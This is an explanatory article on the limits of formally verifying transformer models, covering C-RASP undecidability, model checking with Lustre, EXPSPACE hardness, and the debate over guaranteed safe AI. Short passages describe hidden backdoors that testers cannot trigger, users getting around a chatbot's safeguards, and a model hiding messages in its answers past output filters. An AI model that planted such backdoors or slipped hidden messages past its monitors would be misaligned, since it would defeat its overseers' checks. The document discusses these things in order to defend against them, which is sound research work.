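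The undecidability also applies to transformers that store every number in a fixed number of bits, as long as they don't round inside attention. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang proved in 2025 that these transformers recognise exactly the C-RASP languages. A few bits can be enough to compare two counts, even in a long word. Suppose each *a* has the value 1 and each *b* the value −1, and a word has 500,000 *a*'s and 500,001 *b*'s. The average is about −0.000001, which a model that keeps eight bits after the binary point and rounds down stores as −1/256. With equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s, it stores 0. At any length, the stored value is negative exactly when the *b*'s outnumber the *a*'s. If the model instead rounds each attention weight before averaging, like the fixed-precision softmax models described earlier, the comparison fails and equivalence is decidable. Whether equivalence is decidable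 can therefore depend on when the models round, even if they store the same number of bits.

### No safe length for testing

A length generalization bound would let an engineer check whether two programs are equivalent by testing them on all words up to some length. For each program size, the bound gives a length $N$ such that any two programs of at most that size agree on every word if they agree on all words of up to $N$ symbols. It would also show when a learner's training examples are long enough.

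Yang and colleagues prove that no computable bound of this kind exists for C-RASP, even with two levels of counting. If an algorithm could compute $N$, it could decide whether two programs are equivalent by running both on every word of up to $N$ symbols, but equivalence is undecidable. A suitable $N$ exists for each program size because there are only finitely many programs of that size, but the smallest suitable $N$ grows faster than any computable function as the size increases.

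Even simple equations can require very long tests. If we replace the 2 in the earlier equation $x^2 - 2y^2 = 1$ with 61, the smallest solution in positive integers is $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y = 226{,}153{,}980$. A word that writes out $x^2$ in letters has more than $3 \times 10^{18}$ symbols. The program for this equation rejects all shorter words, so testing it on them cannot distinguish it from a program that rejects everything.

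A computable bound does exist for the fragment C-RASP<sub>+</sub>. Its programs can add counts and compare the sum with a constant, but they can't subtract counts or compare one count with another. They can express "at least five *a*'s" but not "more *a*'s than *b*'s", so the fragment can't define balanced brackets. It has the same expressive power as the fixed-precision transformers that round inside attention. Its bound is exponential. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* shows that a number of examples exponential in the program's size is enough for a learner, which doesn't need every word up to the bound.

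*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* concludes that C-RASP as a whole is too broad for such bounds. It leaves open whether some natural class between the fragment and the full language has practical bounds.

### Counts as running variables

Verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable, so a sound verifier must sometimes fail to answer. Jiang, Hague and colleagues built the first automatic sound verifier for C-RASP in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026). It translates C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software that already has good verification tools.

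A Lustre variable has one value per time step, and its equation can use values from the current step and the previous one. The input word arrives one symbol at a time, and each count becomes a running variable:

```
opens = (0 -> pre(opens)) + (if symbol = '[' then 1 else 0)
```

Here `pre(opens)` is the value of `opens` from the previous step, and `0 ->` supplies the starting value. The bracket program needs three such variables: `opens`, `closes` and `violations`.

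Lustre inputs never end, so the translation adds an end marker to the word and then repeats a filler symbol forever. A question about the program becomes a condition that must hold at every step. Inclusion means that program $P_1$ accepts only words that $P_2$ accepts. Its condition is that whenever a valid word has just ended, either $P_1$ rejected it or $P_2$ accepted it. For equivalence, both must have accepted it or both must have rejected it. A program is empty if it accepts no words, which can be tested as inclusion in a program that rejects every word.

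Kind 2, a model checker for Lustre, then searches for a proof that the condition always holds or for an input that breaks it. If it finds such an input, the translation turns that input back into a counterexample word.

Induction can prove a claim for words of every length. For example, to show that every word accepted by the bracket program starts with an opening bracket, it helps to prove a stronger statement: if the first symbol was a closing bracket, then `violations` is at least 1 after every step. This is true after the first step, when `closes` is 1 and `opens` is 0, and it stays true because `violations` never decreases. The program accepts only when `violations` is 0, so it rejects every word that starts with a closing bracket. A solver for integer arithmetic can check both parts of the induction without running the program on any particular word.

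The hard part is finding the right statement. Undecidability means that no method can find one for every true claim, but many programs people write have a few counters with simple relationships between them. Programs built from equations can be much harder. For the earlier equation $x^2 = 2y^2$, simple inequalities between counters are unlikely to capture the argument about factors of 2, so a checker may well run until its time limit.

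### Eighteen languages

Jiang and colleagues tested their tool on 18 languages, using Kind 2 as part of two larger tasks. In program minimisation, a random local search generates programs smaller than a given one, and Kind 2 tests whether they are equivalent to it. In constraint learning, the search looks for a program that fits a set of labelled examples, and Kind 2 tests whether the program accepts only words that a given specification allows. Every failed test yields a counterexample that guides the next round of the search. The time limit for search and verification together was 300 seconds.

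Minimisation succeeded for 15 languages and constraint learning for 11. Each success includes a proof of equivalence or inclusion for words of every length. The table shows some of the results, with search time first and verification time second.

| Language | Minimisation | Constraint learning |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of *a*'s and nothing else | 1.0 s + 10.0 s | 15.5 s + 8.3 s |
| Comparing the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s | 4.8 s + 19.9 s | 61.4 s + 8.9 s |
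| Balanced brackets | 27.7 s + 41.7 s | failed |
| Equal blocks of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s, in that order | 88.7 s + 42.4 s | failed |
| Up to four alternating blocks of *a*'s and *b*'s | 79.1 s + 59.8 s | 279.4 s + 18.3 s |
| Brackets nested at most two deep | 63.9 s + 90.8 s | 68.5 s + 48.2 s |
| Brackets nested at most three deep | failed | failed |

In the successful runs, verification took between 6 and 91 seconds per task. Jiang and colleagues report the number of rounds but not the result of each check, so we can't tell how many claims Kind 2 proved, refuted or left open, nor whether the ten failures came from the search or the model checker. The benchmark programs are small, often with only a few counters.

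A correct proof of equivalence certifies the wrong property if the specification is wrong. The paper's appendix describes one benchmark as the words that contain at least one *a*, but the program printed for it tests for a *b*. Another benchmark should accept words with at least as many *a*'s as *b*'s, but its printed program reverses the comparison. Swapping the letters is harmless in a benchmark, but it would matter in a specification used to verify a real property.

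### From the program back to the model

Jiang and colleagues propose C-RASP programs as surrogates, simpler models that stand in for a transformer during analysis. But they search for each program using labelled examples of the language, not a transformer's weights, so none of their proofs is about a trained transformer. A proof about a program applies to a transformer only if the two classify every word the proof covers in the same way.

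This agreement is guaranteed when the transformer was compiled from the program, but the same program can describe one trained model well and another badly. For words made of an even number of *a*'s, the search took under two seconds to find a program that classified all its training and test examples correctly. Jiang and colleagues also trained a transformer on this language, and it got only 53% of words with 101 to 150 symbols right. Huang and colleagues used a different training set-up and obtained transformers that did generalise.

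For fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings, translating the weights directly into a program would guarantee that the program agrees with the transformer. The program's size is again the difficulty, because in the translation by Yang and colleagues, the rules for a feed-forward step list every vector the step might receive.

Fitting a program to the transformer's outputs would take less computation, but agreement on a thousand sample words does not prove agreement on all words. Proving that is another equivalence problem, between the program and the transformer itself.

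Counterexamples are easier to transfer from the program to the transformer than proofs are. If the model checker finds a word on which the program violates the property, we can run the transformer on that word. Either the transformer also violates the property, or it disagrees with the program and the word becomes a new example for improving the program.

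## From worst-case hardness to certifying one model

The hardness theorems are about whole classes of transformers, but a company usually wants to certify one model. The theorems may seem to show that it can't:

1. Deciding whether a UHAT accepts any word is EXPSPACE-complete.
2. So no fast method gives the right answer for every UHAT.
3. The company's model is a UHAT, or close enough to one.
4. So no fast method gives the right answer for this model.
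5. Certifying the model requires a method that always gives the right answer.
6. So nobody can certify the model.

No fast method can verify every UHAT, and this doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but the rest of the argument is much weaker.

### What the theorem rules out

No polynomial-time method is sound and complete for all UHATs, even if P equals NP. Such a method would use only polynomial memory, so emptiness would be in PSPACE. But emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete, and by the space hierarchy theorem no EXPSPACE-complete problem is in PSPACE.

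Every sound and complete method is slow on infinitely many UHATs, though different methods may be slow on different ones. If a method were slow on only finitely many, an engineer could store the answers for those in a table and make the method fast on all UHATs, which the worst-case hardness result rules out.

Even a company willing to run a slow search can't count on getting a short, easily checked proof that a UHAT is empty, because no proof system can give every empty UHAT a polynomial-size proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Such proofs would be certificates of emptiness, which would put emptiness in NP. Since NP lies inside PSPACE, emptiness would again be in PSPACE, which contradicts the hierarchy theorem.

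So in any sound proof system with fast checking, some empty UHATs have no short proof of emptiness. Tracking the sizes in this argument gives the stronger result that, for some constant $c > 0$ and infinitely many sizes $n$, the shortest proof for some empty UHAT of size $n$ has at least about $2^{n^c}$ symbols. This applies both to proofs in a formal logic and to the log of a verifier's search.

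Letting the checker question the prover doesn't help. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that if a fast checker can ask an all-powerful prover random questions, the prover can convince it of the answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE.

The same reasoning applies to non-empty UHATs because EXPSPACE is closed under complement. Some UHATs violate the property, but no short evidence of any kind shows that they do.

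For prompts of limited length, a violating prompt is short evidence that a model can violate the property. It is an open question whether the absence of violations always has a short proof. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* points out that such proofs can always exist only if NP equals co-NP.

Emptiness can be undecidable when precision grows. When it is, any sound proof system lacks a proof of emptiness for some empty transformers. If every empty transformer had one, a program could decide emptiness by alternating between searching for a proof and searching for an accepted word, since one of the searches would always succeed.

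*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues for a different limit, on what any one fixed proof system can prove. This limit comes from the amount of information in individual instances and holds regardless of computing power. Any single true statement can be proved in some sound system, if only by taking the statement as an axiom, though such a proof would convince nobody.

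### From every model to this one

The company's model uses softmax, and nobody has proved EXPSPACE-hardness for softmax transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that UHATs overapproximate fixed-precision softmax transformers, but a hardness result for UHATs may not carry over to this narrower class. A weaker version of the argument still holds if P ≠ NP, because verification is NP-hard even for simple networks.

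The step from "every UHAT" to "this model" fails for a more basic reason. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows across infinitely many instances, so they don't apply to a single instance. A yes-or-no question about one fixed model has one fixed answer, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct. The company needs a convincing reason for the answer, and for some models that reason is very short. If an engineer removes the deletion symbol from the model's output layer, the model can never output that symbol, whatever its billions of other weights are.

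Certification doesn't require a complete method either. A sound method may return no answer for many models and still certify this one. Sälzer and colleagues state that even their undecidability theorem does not rule out incomplete methods.

Still, some individual models are hard to certify. One way to build such a model uses a cryptographic hash, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. Suppose someone builds a transformer that accepts a prompt exactly when the prompt's hash equals a stored value. If the builder got that value by hashing a secret prompt, the transformer accepts that prompt, but anyone else would have to invert the hash to find it.

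*Checking Leakage Witnesses* cites two results about hidden backdoors, both of which rest on cryptographic assumptions. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and others showed that someone can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient test detects. In 2024, Andis Draguns and others showed that transformers can contain backdoors that testers can't trigger. These results are a better reason than the EXPSPACE theorem to be pessimistic about a model from an untrusted supplier, because the trigger can be short enough to fit in an ordinary prompt.

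### A finite context window

Every deployed model reads a limited amount of text at once, so in principle the company could test every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols and 1,000 positions, there are

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

inputs. A computer that had tested $10^{18}$ inputs per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than $10^{36}$ of them.

Checking every input takes polynomial time if the window is fixed at 1,000 positions and only the model and its vocabulary can grow. The number of inputs is then at most a polynomial in the vocabulary size, but one of degree 1,000. So a problem can be in P and still be infeasible in practice, just as a single instance of an EXPSPACE-complete problem can be trivial.

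The window does rule out the enormous counterexamples of the counting UHAT. The model produces each new symbol from the text in its window at that moment, so a certificate that no possible window content leads to the deletion symbol guarantees that the model never outputs it, however long it runs. The converse fails, because a window content that leads to the deletion symbol may never come up.

### Whether training produces large counters

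The UHATs in the EXPSPACE-hardness proof contain exact binary counters. It matters whether trained models contain anything similar. Bergsträßer and colleagues call this an open question and describe the experimental evidence as mixed.

Some of the ingredients seem learnable, since the models that Jiang, Hahn and colleagues trained could follow counter machines. But the transformers that Liu and others tested struggled to return the most recently written symbol, an operation the hardness proof requires to compare a row with the row below.

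High accuracy isn't enough for the construction. If a trained checker made one mistake per million cells, it would make about one mistake in every row of $2^{20}$ cells, and the record of a long computation has a vast number of rows. An imperfect copy of the counting UHAT would probably accept some much shorter, flawed word, which would make the violation easier to find.

Training data also doesn't favor such a counter, because on every word short enough to appear in a training set, the counting UHAT behaves exactly like a simpler model that rejects everything. This argument doesn't rule out someone building the counter by setting the weights deliberately, or a model learning smaller counters because they help with arithmetic or tracking nested brackets.

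Verification would still be hard for models guaranteed to contain no large counter, because the 3-SAT reduction for ReLU networks shows NP-hardness without using counters. Proving that a model has no large counter is also a verification task. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest avoiding that task by finding subclasses of transformers that can't encode large counters.

### Hard problems with useful tools

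Computer scientists have dealt with worst-case hardness for decades. SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, is NP-complete, but engineers routinely use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs, sometimes on formulas with millions of variables.

When a partial assignment fails, a modern solver identifies the few choices that caused the failure and adds a clause that rules out that combination. In formulas from engineering, such clauses often eliminate most of the search. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the kind of reasoning these solvers use, needs exponentially long proofs for the simple fact that $n+1$ pigeons can't each have their own hole among $n$ holes.

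Long proofs can also be acceptable. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a question about Pythagorean triples. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and a program checked it.

Software verification tools are also useful, even though the problem is undecidable in general. Microsoft's SLAM project checked whether device drivers followed rules such as never releasing a lock they didn't hold. It replaced the driver with a simpler program that tracked only a few facts, such as whether the driver held the lock. If the simpler program couldn't break the rule, neither could the driver. If the simpler program could break it, SLAM tested whether the real driver could take the same path. If the driver couldn't, SLAM added another fact to track and tried again.

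Bergsträßer and colleagues challenge researchers to apply symbolic methods from automated verification to transformers. Worst-case hardness is not a reason to avoid trying these methods, which handle huge sets of inputs together instead of one by one.

Large models also differ from software in other ways. A driver usually follows the lock rule because a programmer made sure it does, and only a small part of the code is involved. If there is a reason a trained model never outputs some symbol, nobody designed it, and it may involve most of the weights. Attention also lets every position influence many others, so a verifier can't easily ignore most of the computation. And a programmer can fix a bug by changing the faulty line, while retraining a model to remove one violation can change its behaviour elsewhere.

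Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used Python testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The results of VNN-COMP 2026 support him. The tools there could only partly certify small image-classifying transformers, and a model with three billion parameters is about 40,000 times larger than those.

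Another, simpler obstacle is that the property may be false, in which case no sound verifier can certify it, however much memory it has. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recounts that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day.

### Writing the property down

"Never outputs the deletion symbol" is an exact property, but most of the properties people want from a language model are not exact. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the definition would need a detailed model of the world. The requirement could instead be that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also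 disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

A measurable stand-in for harm might work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Andrew Dickson makes a related point about misinformation in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A chatbot's developer can't know who will read a reply, and so can't know whose mind the model of the world would have to include. A genuine photograph can also mislead people when shown out of context.

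Sometimes it is easier to specify a whole system than one of its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where engineers can define a collision even though nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian. A proof that the car avoids collisions then has to cover the road as well as the network, and the main dispute about formal guarantees begins with this requirement.

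### The dispute over formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper, argues for systems with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful system. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better theoretical understanding of engineering later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

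They rank verifiers on a scale instead of asking for a complete one. Level 0 gives no guarantee, and level 10 gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read. The strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier measures how much of the space of possibilities it hasn't covered. Running tests alone achieves little on this scale, since $10^{15}$ tests of the model with 1,000 positions cover only about $10^{-4684}$ of its inputs. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, which a verifier can reach without enumerating inputs. The EXPSPACE theorem doesn't rule out such a bound for any particular model, but it does mean that some UHATs can never have the readable proof that level 10 requires.

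Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world, and gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software for internal errors, but this gave them no information about the physical landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

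*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, answers these objections by arguing that a world model needs to be sound but not exact. For example, a world model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. A monitor can compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe backup if they diverge.

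This gives less protection the longer the system runs. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof covers $n$ steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, so the system meets its specification with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000, which is a good reason to verify short periods and check again after each one.

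In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the agenda "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. He adds that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model still holds. The request for a demonstration is harder to answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

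Dickson's strongest examples also involve broader guarantees than some of the proposals call for. The essay argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating entire human bodies. A commenter objects that the proposal was for something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. The device could meet that specification by comparing sequences against the list, but the specification wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from it. Another advocate, commenting on Dickson's essay, accepts most of its specific points but draws the opposite conclusion, because they expect much more powerful adversaries within a decade.

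Neither side relies much on worst-case complexity. The critics point to the size of models and the difficulty of describing the world, while the advocates need only sound methods that succeed on some systems.

Advocates have since focused more on verifying software. Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA (2025) reported in November that the programme had stopped choosing a team for one of its main parts and widened its toolkit to include software and hardware verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the cancelled part was meant to support a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI. The agency attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, not to a failure of the original idea.

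ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* sets out a new plan to build tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software and other products. As evidence of what such agents can do, it cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also predicts that AI coding agents will make formal verification cheaper. It recommends verifying the infrastructure around AI systems, but acknowledges that this can't remove every risk. This approach avoids analysing billions of trained weights because it verifies programs that have written specifications.

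### What the alternatives guarantee

A company that can't verify its model on all inputs can still get a narrower guarantee.

| Option | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted architecture | The verifier always reaches the right answer for every input it covers | Whether the restricted model is good enough at its job |
| Bounded domain | The property holds for every input in a stated set | Inputs outside the set |
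| Checking each output | No output that fails the check gets through | Violations that the check can't recognise |
| Statistical testing | Violations are probably rare on one kind of traffic | Rare violations, and attackers who choose their inputs |

**Restricting the architecture** removes the hardness by limiting what the model can compute. *Checking Leakage Witnesses* gives a polynomial-time certification method for attention models that process short stretches of text locally and then combine them with a single global head. This restriction is severe, since adding a second global layer can make certification co-NP-complete.

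A more radical option is to replace the network with ordinary code. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss extracting the algorithm that a network has learned and turning it into a program that tools can verify. Deploying that program in place of the network avoids having to prove that the two are equivalent, which is the main difficulty with C-RASP surrogates. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at, but is happy to use it where it can.

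**Bounded domains** work well when the set of inputs is small or has a simple shape. A bank's model that reads only forms with a few fixed fields may have few enough possible inputs to test them all. The guarantee then depends on something enforcing the limit, such as a program that rejects every other input. It also depends on how the model runs. *Checking Leakage Witnesses* tested all 4,096 prompts in a domain on 48 combinations of a model and a planted secret, to find out whether any prompt made the model leak the secret. Processing the prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict for one combination.

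**Checking each output** replaces a question about all inputs with a question about one output. A filter can guarantee that no deletion command gets through, whatever the model does. Only the filter needs verifying, and it can be a short program. But a filter can block only what it recognises. A filter against leaked secrets must also recognise them when they are translated or encoded, and it will miss a secret in a form that no efficient program can decode.

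For harder tasks, the system can require the model to supply a proof with its answer, such as a proof that a piece of code meets its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check such proofs. Some correct answers may have no short proof, and the system would block them.

A correct answer could still carry a hidden message if the model can choose among several correct answers. *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that the model also prove that its answer is the only correct one. The model can then only give that answer or decline to answer, so it can convey at most one bit.

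The same idea works for machines that act continuously. A capable but unverified controller runs the machine, with a simple controller as backup. Before each step, the system checks whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety if the capable controller ran for another couple of steps. If not, the backup takes over. The check covers only a short period, but it requires a sound model of the machine and a trustworthy backup.

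**Statistical testing** is the easiest option to apply to a large model. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers mostly relied on independent testing and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) before releasing frontier models. If $n$ independent random tests produce no violations, the violation rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or about three in a million after a million tests.

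Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is slightly optimistic, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. The 95% upper bound is about three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that the bound stops applying if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

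The choice of test inputs matters even more for a language model. Random strings of symbols are mostly gibberish, so testers sample from realistic traffic, and the bound then applies only to that traffic. An attacker isn't limited to such inputs and needs only one that causes a violation. If three in a million of the $10^{4{,}699}$ possible inputs caused violations, there would be more than $10^{4{,}693}$ of them.
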